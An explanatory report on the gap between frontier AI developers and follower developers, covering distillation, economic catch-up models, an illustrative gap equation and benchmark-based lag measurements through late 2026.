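# How follower AI developers would fare if frontier training stalled or access to teacher models were cut

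## Leaders, followers and how capability passes between them

Large language models are AI systems that write text and computer code, and increasingly operate computers, by producing one token (a small unit of text) at a time. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable models. A larger group of developers in China, the United States and Europe releases models that reach the same level some months later. The frontier is the highest capability any model has reached at a given time, and a follower is a developer whose best model trails it.

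Followers gain from the leaders' work in several ways. The most disputed is asking a leading model a large number of questions and training their own model on the answers. The leading model is called the teacher and the follower's model the student. This raises two questions. If the leaders stopped improving, would the followers catch up, or would they run out of things to copy? And if followers could no longer get answers from the newest models, how far would they fall behind?

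### The developers in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model on the index that *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used to compare releases over time. Its main rivals are OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini models. All three companies keep their models' parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on their own servers and sell access through apps and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let customers' software send requests and receive responses. Most of the followers discussed here instead release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

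The strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, comes from Moonshot AI in Beijing. It has three trillion parameters and is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which appeared in July, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Raschka put it about three months behind the closed models, and the best American open-weight model about six months behind.

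In July 2026, Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand ranked the open-weight developers in *Open models recap*. Lambert writes the newsletter Interconnects and worked on the open Olmo models, and Brand works at the AI company Prime Intellect. They put Moonshot and Z.ai, the maker of the GLM models (also known as Zhipu), at the top. They put DeepSeek and Alibaba just behind. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 caused a stir in January 2025, and Alibaba is a cloud company whose small Qwen models much academic research builds on. Brand added MiniMax, which is publicly traded, like Z.ai, and so is under some pressure to impress.

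Some followers are Western, and a follower need not be trying to catch up with the leaders. Mistral, based in Paris, makes Mistral Large 4. Amazon released Ergo, a model for software engineering and office work, on 1 December (Amazon, 2026). Thinking Machines Lab, the startup of former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, released Inkling in July and a second generation in November. *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (Axios, 2026) describes the company's bet that businesses care more about being able to adapt a model than about having the smartest one.

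Most followers, though not all, are poor by the leaders' standards. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Given how much less such followers spend, their lag of only a few months needs explaining.

### How developers train a model, and where a teacher comes in

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of material. Thinking Machines used 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026). The resulting model has broad knowledge but does not reliably do what a user asks. A teacher model contributes little finished text at this stage, but it can clean, sort and rewrite existing documents, using many tokens to produce a few good ones. Several models can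 do this work, which Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, considers the bulk of distillation and rather benign.

Mid-training continues the same way on a smaller, carefully chosen mix of data, heavy in mathematics, code and worked reasoning. A teacher's full solutions are valuable at this stage, especially its reasoning traces, the long working-out that a model writes before its answer. Traces that also show the teacher using software tools can start teaching the student model to work as an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps.

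The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, all of which a teacher can write. The student picks up the teacher's habits as well as its skills, which is why, Brand observes, some followers' models introduce themselves as Claude. More examples do not always help. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), which describes an earlier Moonshot model, reports that adding human-designed visual examples at this stage made the model generalize worse. Text examples alone worked better, probably because joint pretraining had already linked text and images.

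The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times in a setting called an environment, a check called a verifier scores each attempt, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. When the verifier is automatic, such as a test that a program must pass, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). This stage used most of Inkling's computing after pretraining and involved more than 30 million attempts. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks for Inkling's successor, many with a grader that judged the approach as well as the result.

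A teacher model is harder to use in reinforcement learning because the model being trained has to produce the attempts itself (they must be "on-policy"), since the reward strengthens some of the model's own habits. Generating those attempts is most of the cost, and a teacher can't take over that work. Lambert concludes that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning grows. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, has argued the opposite, because a frontier model can still help by grading the attempts. Lambert replies that paying a frontier model to grade tens of millions of attempts would be ruinously expensive and slow, and might work no better than a grader built for the purpose. His objection seems right if the frontier model grades every attempt, but it is less convincing if a follower has it grade a small sample and then trains a cheap grader on the results.

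A model that never solves a task never earns a reward, so it has nothing to learn from. Developers therefore first train it on example solutions, known as cold-start data. Thinking Machines began with synthetic data from open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, and reports that this step took a small fraction of the computing. The step could still account for much of the benefit if later training would have failed without it. How much a follower could achieve without such data is a central empirical question.

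### Two meanings of distillation

The word "distillation" covers two procedures. The older one comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who wanted to pack the knowledge of a cumbersome model into a small one. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the teacher's scores are $v_i$ and the student's are $z_i$, the softened probabilities are

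$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, flattens the distribution when it is above 1. Training lowers the cross-entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Hinton and colleagues got better results by averaging this with the ordinary loss on the correct answer. They multiplied the soft part by $T^2$, because its gradients shrink as $1/T^2$ and it would otherwise fade as the temperature rose.

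A teacher model completing the sentence "The capital of Australia is" might give Canberra a probability of 0.90, Sydney 0.08 and Melbourne 0.02. At a temperature of $T=2$, these become roughly 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. From this single example, the student learns the right answer and also which wrong answers the teacher considers more likely.

The newer procedure needs only text. The follower collects the teacher's answers and trains the student to predict them. In the example, the student sees only "Canberra". Averaged over many samples, this is equivalent to matching the teacher's probabilities at $T=1$, but each sample gives only a noisy estimate of them. Followers use this form with closed models because, as Lambert notes, an API does not expose what the original method requires. Anyone running an open-weight teacher such as Kimi can read every probability and so use the more exact method,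 which is not possible with a closed model such as Claude.

Neither procedure fully reproduces the teacher model. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made this point to senators in Toner (2026), *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of training, but the developer still needs a training pipeline that can use the data. Someone who stole the teacher's parameters, by contrast, would have the finished model.

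### Other channels

Distillation is one form of spillover, the progress a follower gains from the leaders by any route. Published work is another, and it flows in every direction. Inkling's internal design largely follows that of DeepSeek-V3, so its American developer built on one Chinese follower's architecture and then trained on another's outputs. Epoch AI stresses that the leaders read the same papers, so a technique that helps everyone equally leaves a tenfold gap in computing power unchanged.

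Some know-how is never published. Toner points out that a valuable training secret may be only a sentence or two long, and that researchers carry such secrets in their heads when they change employers. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to Mistral, for example, though many people go the other way. Know-how can also be stolen. In 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications and took details of how the company develops its technology.

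Followers can also buy what the leaders buy, since a market has developed for training data and ready-made environments. When Lambert and Brand visited Chinese developers in April 2026, they were surprised by how little outside data the developers seemed to use. By July they were hearing of new Chinese suppliers and of developers wanting to buy, although Brand was unsure how much of what their hosts had told them to believe. A follower that buys an environment some months after a leader may pay less for it.

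Followers also benefit from simply knowing that something works. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, where once one runner has done it, others know where to put their effort. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers had their own within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. A Moonshot engineer gave Lambert a similar explanation for the company's low costs, saying that it helps to be catching up rather than pushing the frontier. No restriction on APIs would stop followers from learning this way as long as the leaders keep announcing what their models can do.

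Chips are more an input than a form of spillover, but the two are hard to separate because access to a teacher model partly substitutes for chips. A developer that cannot buy enough chips to generate its own synthetic data can pay for a closed model's output, in effect renting the leader's computers. Chinese developers get access to chips through smuggling, data centers abroad (in Malaysia, for instance) and, increasingly, domestic makers.

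### Defining the two scenarios

In a frontier stall, the leading models stop improving while followers continue to develop theirs. How followers fare depends on the cause. If the leaders have hit a technical limit, followers will presumably hit it too, so they would catch up but not overtake unless they found another method. A shortage of money or chips may also affect followers. A startup that depends on the same investors would slow down, while Amazon or Alibaba might not. Leaders could also be pacing, which means deliberately developing more slowly than they could. Followers outside the arrangement would keep going, but the leaders could speed up again at any time and might have continued their research in the meantime.

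Leading laboratories could keep improving their models privately even if released models stalled. Raschka cautions that developers may have reached a given score earlier with private models. If the leaders kept training but stopped releasing, followers would seem to be closing in on the public frontier while the real gap grew. Followers would also have no new teachers, so for them this would amount to the scenario in which access to teacher models is cut. This is plausible, as Brand expects the best models to become less and less available, and cites Anthropic's Mythos, which the company did not open to everyone because the model was skilled at hacking.

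In an access cut, followers can no longer obtain outputs from new frontier models, while the leaders keep advancing. A total cut is hypothetical, but partial ones are under way. Google at first showed Gemini's reasoning traces and then hid them, which Lambert thinks was probably for fear of distillation. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic has stopped users from altering a conversation's history, which makes reasoning harder to extract. Companies also close accounts they suspect. But a partial cut restricts followers only as much as the most lenient leader does, because they can switch to that leader's models. When Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down in late 2026, many Chinese developers turned to Google's models, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*.

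Even after a total cut, followers would still have the outputs they had already collected and could use any open-weight model as a teacher. This would help some more than others. Thinking Machines used open-weight teachers for Inkling, so it would be barely affected at first. Moonshot already has the best open-weight model, so it would have no stronger one to learn from. If this slowed Moonshot down, developers that train on Kimi's outputs would be affected later too.

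Losing computing power is separate from losing access to teacher models, though both are now happening at once. Washington introduced new chip restrictions in November 2026, just as American laboratories were clamping down on distillation. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This forecast covers only the effect of losing computing. If Chinese models do fall further behind in 2027, observers may blame the loss of teacher models for damage that the chip restrictions caused.

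How a follower would fare in either scenario depends on how much of its progress is its own, meaning progress it would have made with no help from the leaders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frontier and a follower each gain 12 points a year on some scale, with the follower 4 points behind. If 9 of the follower's 12 points are its own, losing all spillover from the leaders would widen the gap by 3 points a year. An access cut would widen it by less, because it removes only part of the spillover. In a stall, the follower would pass the old frontier within six months. If only 2 of the 12 points are its own, the gap could widen by as much as 10 points a year without spillover. In a stall, the follower would close the gap for as long as there was something left to copy, then gain only 2 points a year. Measured scores give the follower's total gain but not how much of it is its own,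 so that share has to be estimated from other evidence.

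## What formal models of catch-up predict

Economists have spent decades modeling how countries catch up with the world's technological leaders. A trailing country can improve by inventing new techniques or by adopting ones invented elsewhere, and most of the models assume that adoption yields more the further behind the country is. The models show how a follower's lag, its dependence on the leaders and its prospects if the frontier stalls are connected, which is hard to see without equations. They can't settle how Moonshot or Mistral would fare, because they describe national productivity rather than benchmark scores.

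### Models of countries catching up

Economists call a latecomer's chance to take over ready-made techniques the advantage of backwardness. The idea goes back to the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), he broadly accepted Marx's claim that an industrial country shows a less developed one its own future, since Germany had followed England's path in the later nineteenth century. But he argued that latecomers do not simply retrace the leaders' steps. They can adopt techniques that the leaders had to invent, and they may need different institutions to do it, such as other ways of raising capital.

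Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, turned this advantage into equations. They wanted to explain what education is good for, and pointed out that better-educated American farmers tended to adopt new methods earlier. Let $T$ be the technology a country would use if every new technique spread instantly, and let $A$ be the technology it actually uses. $T$ grows at a constant rate $\lambda$. In their simpler model the country is always a fixed number of years behind, so $A$ today equals $T$ some years ago. Their other model makes adoption faster when there is more to adopt:

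$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \varphi\,(T - A)$$

where $\varphi$ rises with education. A country far behind grows faster than the frontier, but as the gap narrows it has less left to adopt, and its growth slows until it matches the frontier's. From then on, the gap relative to the country's own level, $(T-A)/A$, stays at $\lambda/\varphi$. A faster frontier widens this gap and better education narrows it. If the frontier stagnates, so that $\lambda = 0$, the gap shrinks towards zero. A country in this model invents nothing, so its AI equivalent is a developer that depends entirely on the leaders.

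*Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1995) attributes the slowdown to the cost of copying, which is lower than the cost of inventing over some range but rises as the follower runs out of things to copy. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) gives the cost of copying one more product as $\eta\,(N_2/N_1)^{\sigma}$, where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of products the leader and follower make, and $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are positive constants. With $\sigma = 1$, a follower that has copied 90% of the leader's products pays 1.8 times as much for the next one as it did at 50%. Barro and Sala-i-Martin also concluded that weak intellectual property rights give leaders too little reason to invent and followers too much reason to copy. If this applies to AI, distillation slows the frontier as well as speeding up the followers, and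 an access cut would speed the frontier up again.

Copying and inventing may also require different abilities. *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth* (Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti, 2006) models an economy in which picking the most skilled managers and firms matters more for innovation than for adoption, and therefore more as a country nears the frontier. A country that keeps policies suited to imitation for too long can get stuck short of the frontier. Zilibotti's *Growing and Slowing Down Like China* follows nine emerging economies from the year their income per head passed 15% of the American level. South Korea and Taiwan kept converging for forty years or more, while the others, including Brazil and Thailand, slowed down. An AI developer that had hired and organized itself to make good use of a teacher's outputs could get stuck in the same way if it then needed original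 research.

The version most useful here comes from Aghion and Howitt (2005), in *Appropriate Growth Policy*, because it keeps a follower's own innovation separate from its adoption. The follower's growth rate is

$$\mu_n(\gamma - 1) + \mu_m\left(\frac{1}{a} - 1\right)$$

The term on the left is its own innovation, with breakthroughs arriving at a rate $\mu_n$ and each multiplying productivity by $\gamma$. The term on the right is adoption, where $\mu_m$ is how often the follower takes up a frontier technique and $a$ is its productivity as a fraction of the frontier's. At $a = 0.8$, taking up the frontier technique raises productivity by 25%. At $a = 0.5$, it doubles it. Setting the follower's growth equal to the frontier's rate $g$ gives the steady gap:

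$$\frac{1}{a} - 1 = \frac{g - \mu_n(\gamma-1)}{\mu_m}$$

This is the part of the frontier's growth that the follower can't match by itself, divided by the strength of adoption.

### An illustrative equation for AI developers

The same reasoning gives a simple equation for AI, offered as an illustration and not as a fitted model. Suppose the frontier rises by $g$ points a year on some scale of capability. A follower $G$ points behind gains $h$ points a year from its own work and another $kG$ from spillover, where $k$ is the strength of spillover. The gap then changes at the rate

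$$\frac{dG}{dt} = g - h - kG$$

and stops changing when it reaches $(g-h)/k$.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale, on which the frontier has recently risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones from January 2026. So take $g = 14$ and suppose that the gap of 8 is steady. Many pairs of $h$ and $k$ fit these numbers, including the following three:

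- A fully dependent follower has $h = 0$ and $k = 1.75$. It makes no progress of its own and gains 1.75 points a year for every point it is behind.
- A half-dependent follower has $h = 7$ and $k = 0.875$.
- An independent follower has $h = 14$ and $k = 0$. It would improve as fast as the frontier in complete isolation, and trails only because it started later.

| Follower | Stall: time to draw level | Total loss of spillover: gap after a year | Both at once: time to draw level |
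|---|---|---|---|
| Fully dependent | Never (1.4 points behind after a year) | 22 points | Never (stays 8 points behind) |
| Half-dependent | 9.5 months | 15 points | About 14 months |
| Independent | 7 months | 8 points | 7 months |

In a stall, $g$ falls to zero. All three followers were gaining 14 points a year when the frontier stopped, so they start closing the gap at the same speed. The two that depend on spillover then slow down, because spillover fades as the gap narrows. When the independent follower catches up after 7 months, the half-dependent one is still 1.7 points behind and the fully dependent one 2.9. The half-dependent follower catches up two and a half months later and then moves past the old frontier at 7 points a year.

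The fully dependent follower gets ever closer to the leader's level without reaching it, but this result depends on the form of the equation. In Nelson and Phelps's simpler model, which has a fixed time lag, the same follower would retrace the leader's path, reach the leader's level after 7 months and stop there. It would not overtake the leader in either model.

If the frontier keeps advancing and the followers lose all spillover, $k = 0$ and the gap grows by $14 - h$ points a year, however wide it gets. After a partial loss, the gap eventually levels off, because a follower that is further behind gains more from the spillover that remains. If the half-dependent follower loses half its spillover, $k$ falls to 0.4375 and the steady gap doubles to 16 points. The gap widens slowly, to 10.8 points after one year and 12.7 after two. Halving $k$ doubles the steady gap for any $h$ below $g$, so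 the fully dependent follower's gap would also approach 16 points, but faster.

If spillover ends and the frontier stalls at the same time, each follower can close the gap only through its own progress. This could happen if the leaders paused training and stopped selling access to their models.

### What a steady gap cannot reveal

Before anything changes, all three followers trail by a constant 8 points. This gap alone isn't enough to tell them apart, because $14 - h = 8k$ is one equation with two unknowns. A stable gap therefore doesn't show that followers depend on the leaders, or that they are just as good at research.

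The economic models predict that almost any follower will keep pace with the frontier. In the framework that Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026) present in *Technology and Economic Development*, every follower country eventually grows at the frontier's rate, and its schools and institutions determine only how far behind it settles. A country that grew more slowly for long would fall so far behind that adopting technology would become easy and its growth would recover.

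Measuring how dependent a follower is requires observing how the gap changes after a disturbance. Suppose an unusually strong frontier model widens the gap from 8 points to 12. Six months later, the gap would have narrowed to 9.7 points for a fully dependent follower and 10.6 for a half-dependent one, but would still be 12 for an independent one. Attar used such changes to estimate separate innovation and imitation parameters for 85 countries, using their productivity relative to the frontier from 1960 to 2000.

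Doing the same for AI would be difficult because developers release models only a few times a year and the scores are imprecise. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, is 148 to 159 points, which is wider than the gap itself. Even a good estimate of $k$ would cover spillover of every kind, not only distillation.

The same algebra has a more useful consequence. Once the steady gap is known, $h$ determines $k$, so a single unknown governs both scenarios. In a stall, a follower draws level after

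$$\frac{8}{14-h}\,\ln\frac{14}{h} \ \text{years}$$

and a year after a total loss of spillover its gap is $22 - h$ points. Someone who thinks followers would be helpless without the leaders believes that $h$ is low, and should therefore expect them to come close to a stalled frontier without getting far past it. Someone who fears that followers would race past a paused frontier believes that $h$ is high, and should expect little from cutting them off. It would be inconsistent, at least in this simple model, to argue both that an access cut would cripple followers and that a pause would let them surge ahead.

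The time followers would take to catch up in a stall depends less on $h$ than one might expect. Raising $h$ from 3.5 to 10.5 shortens it from about 13 months to 8. The same change cuts the gap a year after a total loss of spillover from 18.5 points to 11.5. A rough estimate of $h$ may therefore be enough to predict when followers would catch up, but not to predict the effect of losing access or how far followers would get beyond a stalled frontier.

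### Where the assumptions may fail

The stall figures assume that followers' own progress continues at the same rate when the frontier stops. This is reasonable if the leaders pause by choice, but a shared technical limit would lower $h$ as followers approached it. Suppose $h$ falls in proportion to the distance left, so that the half-dependent follower makes 7 points a year on its own at a gap of 8 but only 3.5 at a gap of 4. All three followers then close the gap at the same rate, regardless of how dependent they are. Each is 1.4 points behind after a year, and none overtakes the leaders. A general shortage of money or chips would lower $h$ without imposing a ceiling. If it halved the half-dependent follower's own progress, catching up would take 15 months instead of 9.5.

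The figures for a total loss of spillover are probably too pessimistic as a forecast of an access cut, since followers would keep the outputs they had already collected. If they can keep learning from the frontier as it stood on the day of the cut, but from nothing newer, their target is fixed, as in a stall, while the real frontier moves another 14 points in a year. After that year the gaps are 15.4, 12.5 and 8 points, instead of the 22, 15 and 8 under a total loss. But the old outputs can add at most 8 points, which was the follower's gap at the time of the cut. After two years, the fully dependent follower is 28 points behind and has almost nothing left to learn from those outputs.

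The frontier's speed may also change, for instance if AI systems accelerate AI research. If $g$ rises to 21 while $h$ and $k$ stay the same, the fully dependent follower's gap settles at 12 points and the half-dependent follower's at 16, but the independent follower loses 7 points a year indefinitely because nothing links it to the frontier. Holding $h$ fixed is too pessimistic, since a follower's own models would presumably also speed up its research. Still, followers have lost ground in this way before. In Aghion and Howitt's account, Western Europe caught up with much of American technology after the Second World War but slowed before closing the gap. It then fell back when information technology revived growth at the frontier, because it was less well placed than the United States to benefit.

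Spillover may also stop growing once the gap is wide enough. Benhabib and Spiegel compared the standard model with one in which a follower struggles to adopt technology far more advanced than its own. Data for 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 favored the second model, though not decisively. They estimated that 27 countries had too little schooling in 1960 to keep up with the United States, and 22 of these did fall further behind. An AI developer short of engineers or computing power might similarly be unable to use everything it could learn from a much stronger model. If the half-dependent follower could absorb at most 10 points a year from others, it could keep pace with a frontier moving at 17 points a year, but would fall further and further behind one moving at 21.

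The most doubtful assumption, however, is that $h$ would stay the same after an access cut. In Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson's model, countries choose between imitation and innovation, and those far behind concentrate on imitation because it yields more. A developer's $h$ may therefore be low only because copying is easy. If copying became impossible, the developer would move people and chips into its own research. If this raised the half-dependent follower's $h$ from 7 to 10, its gap a year after losing all spillover would be 12 points, not 15.

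Computing needs could lower $h$ instead, since the developer would have to use some of its own chips to replace the outputs it used to buy. If $h$ fell to 5, the gap would be 17 points. The effect of an access cut depends on how much progress a developer could make after reorganizing, with the chips it then had, and its record from when copying was easy is an imperfect guide to that.

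## How far followers trail: the measurements

We can measure how far a follower trails in points or in time. The score gap is the number of points between its model and the best closed model on the same day. The time lag is how much earlier a closed model first reached the follower's score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has an ECI score of 151.6 in a table Epoch AI published that May. The best closed model on that day had 157.7, so the score gap was about 6 points. The first closed model to pass 151.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025, so the time lag was five months.

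The score gap changes only when a model is released, while the time lag also grows between releases. Three days after Kimi K2.6 appeared, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The score gap jumped to nearly 8 points, while the time lag grew by three days. By the end of May, Kimi K2.6 was more than six months behind. The average lag over all days is therefore longer than the average over release days, when a follower's lag is shortest.

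The estimated lag also depends on the starting date, because the frontier moves in steps. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and closed models made little progress on the index until Gemini 3 Pro in November. Describing Kimi K2.6 as slightly better than GPT-5 and counting from GPT-5's release puts it more than eight months behind instead of five.

### Putting different tests on one scale

Both measures need a scale that covers models from different years, and no single benchmark stays useful that long. The chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis names four benchmarks that helped define the frontier in mid-2023, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Leaders and followers would now both get nearly all of those problems right, so the test can no longer separate them.

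Exam designers solved a similar problem with item response theory, which estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. If model $i$ has capability $\theta_i$ and task $j$ has difficulty $\delta_j$, the chance that the model solves the task is

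$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

CAISI finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together. This lets it compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. It rescales the capabilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, scores 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 999 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 76% chance of success and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance.

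The ECI uses the same idea with whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Epoch AI anchors the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It refits the index as new results arrive, so other models' scores can change. OpenAI's o3 scored 144 in October 2025 and 147 in May 2026, so its gap to GPT-5 shrank from 6 points to less than 3, although neither model had changed. Gaps from different editions of the index are therefore only roughly comparable.

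### Why 8 points can mean four months or seven

Epoch AI puts the average gap from 1 January to 28 May 2026 at 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. At its average pace of 14 points a year, the frontier takes nearly seven months to gain 8 points, but Epoch AI reports a lag of four months.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI handles uncertainty. It randomly resamples its benchmark scores many times, refits the index to each resample, and counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed model if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. A follower that is probably still worse can pass this test, so four months is closer to the shortest lag consistent with the data than to the most likely one. When Epoch AI required the follower's best estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The rest of the difference is presumably because frontier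 models improve at an uneven pace. Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Six or seven months therefore seems a fairer estimate of the gap in early 2026 than four.

The conversion between points and months also changes with the frontier's speed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, higher than the earlier trend would have predicted. The highest score in April was 159. Refitting may account for some of the difference, but taken at face value, the frontier gained 15 points in six and a half months, or about 27 a year. At that pace, an 8-point gap equals a lag of only three and a half months. A follower could keep the same time lag, or even shorten it, while falling further behind in points. If the frontier stalled, the score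 gap would be the more relevant measure, because it is the distance followers would still have to cover.

The score gap can change quickly. It was 5 points on 1 September 2026, according to *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) by Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied behind them at 166. Fable 5.2 then beat the previous record by 5 points, so a single release widened the gap by its full September size.

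### Averages over longer periods

Epoch AI's earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, put the average lag at three months (3.5 before rounding), with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. This estimate averaged over score levels instead of days, but it similarly counted near misses as catching up, so DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points, counted as having caught up with GPT-4, with 126. The later estimate of four months is inside the earlier interval, so the difference between the two figures is not evidence that followers fell further behind.

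On the same index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This lag is longer than the open-weight average partly because the comparison leaves out Meta's Llama models, which kept the open-weight lag short until mid-2024. Since then, the best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese.

The average lag for open-weight models is measured from whichever one is ahead at the time, so most individual developers trail by more. Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 146.6 in February 2026, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed about ten months earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was about six months behind then.

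The most recent broad comparison, by Raschka, uses an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged by 93 days and Ergo by 177. Kimi's lag is counted from 1 September and Ergo's from 9 June, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, so the model was only one to two months behind at its release.

Mozilla also estimated a lag of about 4.4 months from data collected by METR, which measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla found that this task length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates held, the lag would shrink. But few open-weight models have METR results, so the faster rate may not last.

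### Public and private tests

Anyone can download a public benchmark's questions and often its answers. Developers can tune their models to them on purpose, or train on them by accident because copies circulate online. A private benchmark makes both harder.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much this could matter. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, gave each field equal weight and committed to the list before seeing the results. Six of the benchmarks show where the difference arose:

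| Benchmark | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
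| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |

The most informative comparison is between the two software benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 percentage points on the public one and by 34 on the private one. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports similar gaps for GLM-5.2, which trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public benchmark and 36 on the private one.

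Tuning to public tests is a plausible explanation but probably not the only one. All three models score close to 100% in mathematics, so that benchmark could not show a difference even if one existed. The hacking puzzles are public, yet DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly on them. DeepSeek had not reported results for that benchmark, so it may have had less reason to prepare for it. The puzzles may also be harder and require more independent work over many steps than the questions DeepSeek V4 Pro did well on.

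A wider set of 17 benchmarks shows a similar split. The comparison sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measures how long open-weight models took to reach each one after a closed model had. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 reached 4.3 months later. Based on about 110 such intervals, the estimated lag in spring 2026 was 8 to 10 months on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones. The private tests again differ in kind from the public ones, because they include all three benchmarks classed as reasoning tests. It is therefore hard to tell whether followers do worse because the questions are secret or because they are weaker at that sort of reasoning.

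Leaders also present their models favorably. SPAR (2026), a research program, compared 194 pairs of developer-reported and independent scores and found that the developers' figures were 5 percentage points higher on average. This gap did not differ statistically significantly between American and Chinese developers. That is consistent with the private-test results, because a model tuned to a public benchmark will score well on it no matter who runs the test, so comparing two runs of the same benchmark can't detect the tuning.

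### Cybersecurity

Governments have tested followers most closely on hacking, because an open-weight model's safeguards are easy to remove. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty.

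AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it used fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also could not tell whether a model that got stuck lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep to a long plan.

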